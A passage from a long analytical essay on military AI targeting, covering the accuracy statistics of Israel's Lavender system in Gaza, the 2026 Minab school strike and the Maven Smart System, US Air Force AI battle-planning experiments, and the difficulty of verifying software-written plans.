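The figure measures what statisticians call precision, the share of marked people who, in the analysts' view, belonged to Hamas. It does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. It also differs from the share of civilians whom the software classified correctly, which would look far more impressive, as in the Patriot example. If Lavender rated two million people who were not militants, 3,700 wrong entries would mean it misclassified only about one in 540 of them.

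A sample of several hundred also leaves some uncertainty. With 300 names, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the list might have held from 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

A bigger problem is that the analysts may have counted some civilians as correct identifications. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers as well as fighters. The IDF's definition of a lawful human target covers members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in hostilities. A person can therefore belong to Hamas in some sense without being a lawful target. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the analysts who checked the sample used the term as loosely, the 90% figure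 would be too high. Abraham elsewhere describes the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing, which suggests the analysts applied a stricter test, but the military has not published the criteria.

The sample also covered only one point in time. People in Gaza kept changing phones and moving house as the war went on, so a phone used by the right man in October might have been used by his cousin in December. Even if the name was correct, an officer could not tell from it who else was in the building. According to Abraham's sources, the army estimated the number of occupants by taking the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left. A house of ten in a half-empty district counted as five people, even if several displaced families had moved in.

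### The threshold behind each name

Lavender gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100, so somebody had to decide what score made a person a target. B. said that the number of targets depended on the threshold the army set, and that on days when it ran short of targets it attacked people with lower scores. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, he said, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

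In an invented example with the same totals as before, Lavender marks 20,000 people at a threshold of 80, 1,000 of them wrongly. The army needs more targets and lowers the threshold to 60, which adds 17,000 people, 2,700 of them wrongly. The whole list is 90% accurate, but the error rate is 5% among the original names and about 16% among the new ones. In effect, whoever lowered the threshold accepted 2,700 more mistaken entries to add 14,300 more militants.

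The officer approving a single name sees none of this, only a man whom the system has marked. The entry looks the same whether the man qualified at 80 or only at 60. Showing the officer a score of 67 would help only if someone had tested how many people with scores around 67 really are militants, and the test that Abraham describes gave one figure for a whole sample. An officer who handles dozens of names a day may notice that more policemen are appearing, as B. did. By then the threshold has changed, and he is still under instruction to treat each result as an order.

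The army used other thresholds in the same way. Abraham's sources said that it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. A soldier told the Post that in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, software estimated occupancy by counting the mobile phones connected to a nearby tower. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less got a green light, and the case could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. In each of these cases, a preset number determined much of what the IDF says its people judge separately for each strike.

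Setting such a threshold is in effect a command decision, because it determines how much risk to civilians the military will accept. It is less clear who made these decisions. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says that officers set Lavender's threshold, but does not give their rank. One of Abraham's sources said that he once added some 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. According to the Post, analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the daily reports to senior commanders did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander could therefore think he was approving an analyst's judgement when the analyst had relied on Lavender.

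### What would settle the dispute

The accounts conflict on three points. The IDF denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist, while the officers and the Post's sources describe a score that does this. The IDF says analysts independently examined each target, while officers say that for many junior suspects they checked only the suspect's sex. The IDF says it assessed civilian harm separately for every strike, while Abraham's sources describe a fixed allowance for civilian harm.

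Better testimony would help, but records could settle all three questions. Lavender's design documents and a sample of its output would show whether it scores people. The approval logs would show how long each entry stayed open and whether the analyst looked at the sources, if the system recorded this. The written order that opened the lists to general use, if there was one, would show what the army required of its officers. Strike files would show whether the civilian estimates led to different decisions in different cases or just fell under the same limit. The Vincennes inquiry could correct the crew's account because investigators had the ship's tapes. No outside body has comparable access to the Israeli army's records, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without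 it. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice also raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions, so judges might eventually ask for some of this material.

Evidence from 2025 concerns the scale of the technology's use more than these disputed points. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025), based on internal company data, found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the 7 October attack. The increase suggests that AI was more than a marginal aid in the war, but it doesn't show whether an analyst spent 20 seconds or an hour on a name. On its web page, marked as updated in October 2026, the military still says that neither system selects targets and that an analyst must assess the intelligence before proposing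 one.

Some of the evidence investigators would need may not exist. In earlier wars in Gaza, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike on a human target to learn whether he had died and how many civilians had died with him. In this war the army dropped that step for the junior suspects Lavender had marked, to save time. For those strikes, a complete set of logs might show who approved a name, when, and after how many seconds, but not whether the man was in the house when the bomb hit it.

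## The Minab school strike and the Maven system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had used the Maven Smart System to prepare its targets. Part of the dispute over Gaza is about names that software put on a list, but in Minab people had classified the site as a naval facility years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry after the site became a school. Maven helped planners process that entry and many others quickly, and some staff expected it to catch such mistakes.

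The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Bloomberg has since given the fullest account of the inquiry in two articles published in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and, later, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Both rely on unnamed officials, as do CNN's reports from July. The accounts agree on most points, but officials close to a disaster may prefer to stress other people's mistakes. The Pentagon has not released the report they describe.

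### How Maven works

Project Maven was the Pentagon's programme to speed up targeting with AI. Google was its first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. Shabibi (2026) describes the resulting technology in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept. Several contractors trained computer-vision programs on large amounts of drone video and other imagery to detect objects and possible targets. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines the results with other feeds on one display. By 2026 the system combined more than 150 data inputs, according to the later Los Angeles Times article.

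A detection program might add a lorry-mounted rocket launcher to the system by labelling it in drone video. An officer who finds the label convincing alongside the other feeds can nominate the lorry as a target. The software then helps to rank it and proposes a weapon within range. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* compares using the system to ordering a takeaway from a menu of suggestions.

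A military database already lists a naval base's location and category, so no program has to find the base in a video. If the category is wrong, better image recognition will help only if someone runs it on a new picture of the site and compares the result with the database.

CSET reported in 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that tested Maven in exercises, thought about 20 people using the system could match the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known estimate of the labor Maven saves, but it is the unit's own, it compares exercises with a real war, and it measures output rather than accuracy. Many of the 2,000 must have spent their days copying data between systems, but some of them looked at the images, and a staff of 20 has far fewer people who might notice that an image is old.

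Public figures on accuracy are also dated. In Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited these figures after Minab. The current programs are probably better, since image recognition has improved a lot in two years. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish missed objects from mislabelled ones, and only mislabelling is likely to put a civilian vehicle on a target list. These rates don't explain the Minab strike, which the sources attribute to an old database entry rather than a misread image.

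### Early use in Syria and Somalia

American forces deployed Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, long before the Iran war, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, on which Shabibi draws. The number of strikes the algorithms have contributed to is still classified.

One of these strikes happened in October 2019 in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. American forces had pointed most of their surveillance at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

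Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The commander then had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the people inside were a threat, although nobody had been watching the vehicle before. Human observers might have misjudged the men too if they had spotted the vehicle. But a detector that finds more objects leaves a commander with more of these judgements to make in the same amount of time.

Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the system had made strikes more accurate. These findings are a reasonable challenge to the claim that AI targeting has already been shown to protect civilians, but they are weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that from 2017 US forces could attack anyone they deemed a member of the militant group al-Shabab,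 whereas previously the person also had to present a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack. The military acknowledged 47 strikes in 2018 and another 27 in roughly the first quarter of 2019.

More strikes can raise total harm even if each one becomes safer. If the number of strikes doubled while civilian deaths per strike fell by a quarter, total deaths would still rise by half. Researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven to separate its effect from that of the rules, but the Pentagon withholds that information.

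The underlying counts also have problems. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia, so Airwars, which uses broad criteria, may attribute some of their strikes to the United States. Some of the worst errors seem to have been entirely human. In April 2018, a US task force watched live video of a pickup truck, logged each "adult male" who got in, and then killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes the team as confused, partly inexperienced, and working under the loosened rules.

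### How a school kept a naval base's label

The Minab school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school was also easy to find online, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documented.

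In 2019, an American intelligence analyst looking at possible future targets in Iran saw that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. The analyst reportedly told one other person. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". Its partly automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The June Los Angeles Times article reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. The doctrine also makes MIDB the national database for no-strike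 lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. An uncorrected entry can therefore make a school look like a target and keep it off the no-strike list.

The staff who prepared the strike used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says this imagery did not show the school. That is a little puzzling, because it would date from about 2019, and commercial images already showed the wall and the play markings by then. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported or had too little detail. The signs may also have been there without anyone looking for them, since a reviewer who has just read "naval facility" may take a walled yard for a parade ground.

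### How the entry became a target

In the last days of February, the Trump administration asked for an overwhelming opening attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had to finalise the list quickly. They entered the Minab site, still with its old classification, into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and work out how each target served the objectives. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced much of this work to several minutes.

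Analysts tried to update old records before the war. They reportedly began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left many fixed sites unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. This order makes some sense, because a missile launcher can move within an hour and a naval base cannot. But a fixed building's use can change, and its record may then have the right coordinates but the wrong description.

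Three people told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in the military's systems that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike. The records came from both MIDB and MARS, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The reporting does not quote an alert on the Minab entry itself or name the commanders.

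CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, so hundreds of entries may have carried these alerts. If almost every entry has an alert, a commander can't use the alerts to identify which site has become a school, and people soon learn to click past them. But so many alerts do show that nobody has checked the list properly, and a commander could respond by asking for more time or removing the unverified entries.

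The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have reviewed the site. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of targets and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, went from ten specialists to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that it later refilled a handful of positions. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. The officials attributed its absence both to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning, but they were unsure whether a review would have caught the error. A specialist who mapped the neighbourhood from fresh sources would have had a good chance of finding the school, which had a website, but checking only the official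 database would have turned up the same label everyone else saw.

### The strike and the death toll

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The school was one of several buildings attacked. The Business Standard's investigation found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring IRGC facility on the same day, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile.

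Counts of the dead differ, and American officials have not published one.

| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials | 175 | 168 |
| Airwars (2026) | at least 157 | the vast majority |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

Airwars tried to identify each victim by name and reconstructed family trees, so its list shows siblings together and children with parents who also died. It gives its figure as a minimum and also counts at least 95 wounded. Point.md's *Разведка США допустила просчеты, приведшие к атаке на школу в Иране*, a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's June article, breaks down the Iranian officials' figure. These sources differ more on the number of children killed than on the number of adults, but all put the number of children at well over a hundred.

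Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The government has been much less clear in public. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Even if the base was active, this doesn't explain the attack on the school building, which had been behind its own wall for years. In July, President Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

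### What each person could know

The 2019 analyst had the most useful knowledge, having seen that the site no longer matched its description, but had the least influence on the strike. The analyst recorded the discrepancy in the wrong system, seven years before anyone approved an attack, and so had no order to refuse and probably didn't know the entry was still in use. Pressing colleagues harder might have helped, but an organisation that relies on an analyst's persistence to correct one line in a database will miss many corrections. Other reviewers of the building later failed to get the entry changed too.

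The New York Times reported that targeting officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. These officers knew the site's label and could presumably have found the image's date by opening it, but they could not see the analyst's remarks in the database they were using. They would have learned more from a recent commercial image or an internet search than from the official record. No published account suggests that they thought the site was a school and went ahead regardless. Investigators found that staff had high confidence in the IRGC label throughout the process.

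That confidence may have grown as the entry passed from one reviewer to the next. If an imagery specialist, a weapons planner and a lawyer all start from the database label, their approvals of the same folder don't strengthen the evidence, though they can look like three separate confirmations. A display that merges 150 inputs can make the shared starting point harder to notice. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* similarly argues that people cannot easily correct a mistake when they share the assumption behind it and have no independent reason to doubt it.

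A senior commander would not normally study the roof of one building out of 1,000. But the commanders, unlike their subordinates, had the authority to stop the process. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders also had warnings that the intelligence was stale. They could order target vetting, an optional recheck in which intelligence agencies look at disagreements about a target and at any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a planned campaign. According to the same reporting, Central Command did vet targets before the war, but Point.md's summary says it is unclear whether this included the fuller procedure with new images. So the commanders may have thought the targets had been checked when the vetting had only repeated what was in the file.

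The crew that launched the missiles knew least. Before launch, a ship loads a Tomahawk with the target's coordinates, a route, a flight profile and digital terrain maps (The EurAsian Times, 2026). Like the F-16 pilot, a sailor can confirm the coordinates but cannot see the building, and a school's coordinates look like any others. As far as anyone has reported, the missiles worked as designed. Even a crew member determined to refuse an unlawful order would have had no reason to suspect this one, so the only people with a realistic chance of preventing the strike worked far from the ship.

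### How much time there was for each target

The New Indian Express reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets "in a matter of days". The number of review teams is not public, so the time per target can only be estimated by assuming one. If ten teams worked around the clock for three days, each on one target at a time, they would have 720 team-hours, or about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

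| Time available | 1 team | 10 teams | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 minutes | 43 minutes | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| 14 days | 20 minutes | 3 hours 22 minutes | 16 hours 48 minutes |

The second row is there because the deadline is disputed. In a 13 July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators object that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Both versions could be true if planners started early but were told only near the end that the first day had to be very large.

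Every step, including the choice of weapon, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal review, has to fit into forty-three minutes. That is too little time to send a satellite over the site and wait for the results. When the military set out to update several thousand old targets in North Korea in 2017, it needed more than a year to refresh the critical information. Nobody could have done the same for Iran in three days, even with Maven.

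But catching the Minab error would not have taken that much effort. If one person spent five minutes comparing each of 1,000 sites with a recent commercial image and a public map, the job would take about 83 hours, or a little over eight hours for ten people. If this turned up 200 doubtful sites, ten teams could divide them up, spend two hours on each and finish in 40 hours. A quick comparison would miss a civilian clinic inside an unmarked building, and public maps contain mistakes, but a school with painted walls, a football pitch and a website is among the easiest sites to identify.

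So the shortage of time seems to be a partial explanation at best. If Maven cut hours of list-building to minutes, the staff could have spent the time saved on checks like this, but it appears to have gone to meeting the pressure for more targets. The United States also set its own deadline, since it was deciding when the war would start, and the building in Minab could not move. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and believed that a missile was coming at them. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's general counsel's office, made the same distinction to Bloomberg. She accepts that haste causes errors in an emergency but thinks that a rush to hit planned targets is different, especially in an operation launched by choice.

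### Whether Maven was at fault

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not cover.

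Cooper has said that Central Command uses AI to get through vast amounts of information quickly, but that people make the final decisions about what to attack and when. No published evidence shows that software chose the school independently. People wrote the original entry, put it into Maven, and reviewed and approved the result. Semafor's sources also blame humans rather than AI.

This is convincing about where the error came from, but less so as a full account of why nobody caught it. The officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. The officials did not know where that expectation came from. To an officer who believes that a system checks every record for staleness, an unflagged record looks as if it has passed, but the missing flag means nothing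 if the system performs no such check. The Patriot crew likewise read too much into the Tornado's missing IFF reply.

The expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the military's systems did warn about old data. The alerts may have appeared in MIDB and MARS but not on the Maven screens most staff were using. Or junior staff may have assumed that someone senior had dealt with the alerts, when the seniors had bypassed them. The first failure would call for a change to the software, and the second for a rule about who may dismiss a warning and whether they must record a reason. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators had computer logs, targeting records and operational communications, which should allow them to tell the two failures apart.

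We also don't know how much Maven's ranking mattered. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the mistake. A Guard naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz was an obvious candidate for a first strike, since planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and planners working on paper might well have listed it too. Maven may have had a larger effect on the length of the list. A staff that can process 1,000 targets in a few days will probably be ordered to do so, and 1,000 entries from an old database will contain more mistakes than 100 would.

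After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check some officers mistakenly thought they had was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. The new functions will need testing, since staff may rely on them even more than they relied on the supposed earlier check. A tool that searches only the official databases could also miss remarks like the analyst's from 2019.

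Nobody has said publicly what the anomalies were or whether other targets from the first day had the same problem. Cooper told the Senate in May that the school was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. The Miami Herald contrasted his claim with contrary findings by human rights groups and journalists. A count like his depends on how thoroughly the military looks for civilian casualties. As of early July, nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. But Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, so commanders who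 were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

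## Machines that write battle plans

Before the Minab strike, Maven helped staff process targets that people had already entered in a database. Other software does more of a commander's job by drafting whole courses of action, including aircraft, weapons, routes and timings. The US Air Force has tested such tools in simulated battles since 2025. It reports that they plan much faster than people and, in one comparison, better. A person still picks the plan, but has less evidence to judge it by than someone checking a target. An officer who doubts a target can look for a newer photograph, but an officer who doubts a plan has to predict how the attack would go.

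### The Air Force's planning experiments

The experiments are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In a typical two-week sprint in Las Vegas, programmers watch military crews plan without help, build software for the same job and then let the crews try it. *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (MilitarySpot, 2025) describes the first sprint, which American and Canadian operators took part in during spring 2025. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the series, says he wanted to know whether AI was ready, what tools companies could already offer and how good they were. That makes the sprints closer to product trials than to controlled experiments, and Ohlund's team is also responsible for developing the tools.

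In the second sprint, in summer 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Henley's public affairs release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, gives the official results. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than crews working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

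Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, was more cautious. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds and the crews 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. For instance, it proposed an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would have blocked the sensor. He also counted ten options from the software and three from the crew, a ratio of about three to one rather than 30 to one. The two officials were probably counting different things.

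The eight seconds cover only the writing of the plans. The software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution to one problem would need 50 minutes, three times as long as the crews took to plan from scratch. So in practice the officer will read only the first few. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the software ranked its solutions by the situation and the commander's intent. The ranking therefore largely determines which plan the officer chooses, and if it puts the best plan in 40th place, the officer will probably never see it.

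### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

The third sprint, later in 2025, came closer to what a commander does. American, British and Canadian operators worked with seven teams on sequences of actions, such as moving aircraft to new bases or attacking a distant target. A bomber might approach from several directions, each with different dangers and different needs for tankers, cyber support and protection from air defences. Henley reports the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

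| | Second sprint | Third sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a sequence of actions |
| Software's time | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Crews' time | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software's usable plans | Accuracy similar to the crews' | 97% for the best tools |
| Crews' usable plans | No percentage published | 48% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column compare the best software with typical human performance, so they are less decisive than they look. Suppose seven tools scored 97, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60 and 50%. Their average would be 71%, still above the human score of 48% but much less striking than 97%, and a unit that bought the worst tool would gain almost nothing. The best human crew may also have done far better than 48%.

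The meaning of "viable and tactically valid" matters just as much. Henley does not say who judged the plans, what criteria they used or whether they knew which plans came from software. More than half of the plans from trained crews failed, which is surprising. Perhaps the judges were strict, or the crews were short of time on an unfamiliar problem. Ohlund says the software took into account factors including risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routing. If the judges mainly checked that aircraft had enough fuel and arrived in the right order, software that calculates fuel and timing would naturally score well. This would be a real advantage, since a plan is useless if the aircraft run out of fuel, but it wouldn't show that the software had good judgement about when or where to attack.

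Weather is a more specific worry because it exposed a flaw in the second sprint and the simulation in the third could not fully include it. People had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the false outputs that language models sometimes produce. This is somewhat encouraging, but one American participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions", which gave her crew a start but needed more work.

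No simulation can show how a plan would fare against an enemy who acts in ways the simulation's designers didn't anticipate. The crews also knew that nobody would die if they chose a bad plan. The Air Force has still continued its experiments. After one called MASH in May 2026, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was continuing (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later sprint in which a member of the Space Force led the crew and competing companies' programs ran in one government-owned testing environment. An Air Force officer said that the organisers had designed the process so that successful tools could move to classified networks for operational use. Before that happens, somebody outside the programme should see how the judges scored the plans.

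### An artificial commander in a Chinese laboratory

A Chinese project went further by giving software the commander's role. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" for large computer war games. It made decisions without human help and stood in for senior officers because too few of them could take part. The researchers modelled it on experienced commanders and limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does.

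They confined the program to the laboratory because the Communist Party's principle that the Party commands the armed forces rules out handing real command to a machine. This principle concerns authority, so it doesn't settle whether the program's plans are any good. It might still allow a real headquarters to use them, since a general who signed one would remain the commander, in China or anywhere else.

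A war game makes a planning program look easier to test than it is, because the game measures success only under its own rules. Each game ends in a win or a loss, so researchers can run it thousands of times and keep whatever wins. But if the game assumes that enemy units retreat after losing a third of their strength, the program may learn plans that work only against units that retreat.

### Why a plan is hard to verify

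Suppose a brigade has to cross a river and the software recommends a ford in the north over a bridge in the south. The staff can check parts of this plan. They can calculate whether the trucks have enough fuel to reach the ford, and they can send a drone to look for the enemy guns that the software has marked near the bridge. But the recommendation also relies on a forecast that the enemy will keep its reserves in the south. The staff cannot check that forecast yet, and the enemy may not decide until it sees the brigade move. Sensors also cannot determine whether a faster crossing is worth a higher risk of casualties, so someone must make that judgment.

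The result of one battle is also weak evidence of how good a plan was, because luck plays a part. In principle, luck averages out over many trials. Suppose that one planning program leads to success 70% of the time and another 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 350 comparable battles with each program. A testing office can show a vehicle detector 350 images in an afternoon, but no army fights 700 comparable battles, and the enemy would adapt to the plans if one did.

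Commanders have usually checked a plan by questioning the planner, but this works less well with a language model. If a commander asks why the plan crosses a river at a particular ford, the model generates text that fits the question and the plan. It has no readable record of the calculation that produced the plan, so its answer may be sensible but have little to do with why the ford was chosen. People also misremember their reasons, but a commander can learn an officer's blind spots over years of working together.

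An officer can partly check a model's explanation by changing the facts it cites and asking for the plan again. If the model recommends a ford because the southern bridge is supposedly too weak for tanks, the officer can change the input so that the bridge is strong enough. If the model still recommends the ford after several such runs, the bridge's weakness was probably not the deciding reason. This test doesn't show whether the ford is the better choice.

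Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, would begin with narrow uses of AI. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people then have a fairly good idea of what the output should look like and can notice when it is wrong. That is sensible, but it works best for plans that the staff could have written themselves. Software that explores thousands of options is attractive because it may find a plan that nobody on the staff would have thought of, and their intuition is a poor guide to such a plan.

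### Judging fit instead of reliability

Pfaff, the Army War College scholar, proposes judging "fit" instead of reliability when software writes plans. He borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what the enemy will do next, has no objectively correct answer. Fit is his test for mysteries, and he applies it to the people and software together.

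He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system picks out relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without requiring too much effort. Inferential fit is whether people and software arrive at plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether feedback then improves the next round. The staff would assess all three in every decision cycle, looking for signs that their understanding no longer matched the situation.

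In the river example, the staff might notice on the second day that the enemy's reserves had moved north, contrary to the forecast. A team with good fit would question the forecast and the plan built on it, while a team with poor fit would ask the software for a faster route to the same ford. Exercises could measure this fit, which seems more useful to examine than the program's average score. An umpire could announce that a bridge had collapsed and time how long the team took to notice that its plan no longer worked. The airfield closures that the Air Force fed in by hand could have tested this, but Henley does not report how the tools or crews responded to them.

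Fit depends on feedback, however, and some mistakes produce very little. Before the Minab strike, many people had handled the same wrong label and nothing had corrected them. A staff assessing its own fit each day could have found its picture clear, its reasoning coherent and its decisions prompt. Pfaff writes that predators need to catch only enough of the prey they chase to survive. But a predator that misses loses only a meal. An army that learns from its errors may be adapting well by this standard, even though those errors harm the people it hits by mistake.

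Pfaff also does not say how poor the fit must be before a unit should stop using a system. Commanders would have to judge that for themselves, often under pressure to keep going. Fit therefore seems useful alongside reliability testing, but not as a replacement for it. The staff still need to know how often the software misplaces enemy guns, because even a team that adapts well can lose a day's fighting because of bad coordinates.

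### Fifteen thousand reasons to suspect a house

The way a person phrases a question can also mislead them, even when every item the software returns is genuine. The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet hostile to the American military, relays an example that Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, gave in an interview in autumn 2026. Someone suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby has a military connection. They ask an AI system to find evidence for the idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that appear to confirm the suspicion, but the house may still be the wrong target.

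Fifteen thousand matching items are strong evidence against a house only if an innocent house would produce far fewer. Suppose the system searches ten million messages, images and vehicle sightings. Fifteen thousand is 0.15% of that, and a detail such as a black pickup fits many households. An analyst could run the same request on 20 other houses in the district. If those return about 14,000 items each, the original 15,000 are almost no evidence. If they return 200 each, the house stands out, but the analyst would still have to check whether one informer's report had been copied into hundreds of summaries. Asking the system for the strongest evidence that the house is civilian would also help.

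The same thing can happen with plans. An officer who already prefers the ford and asks for reasons to use it will get a well-organised case for it, though another officer could get an equally good case for the bridge from the same data. According to the Iranian report, Moore wants people to spend the time AI saves on human judgement, including examining the chain of evidence and independent sources.

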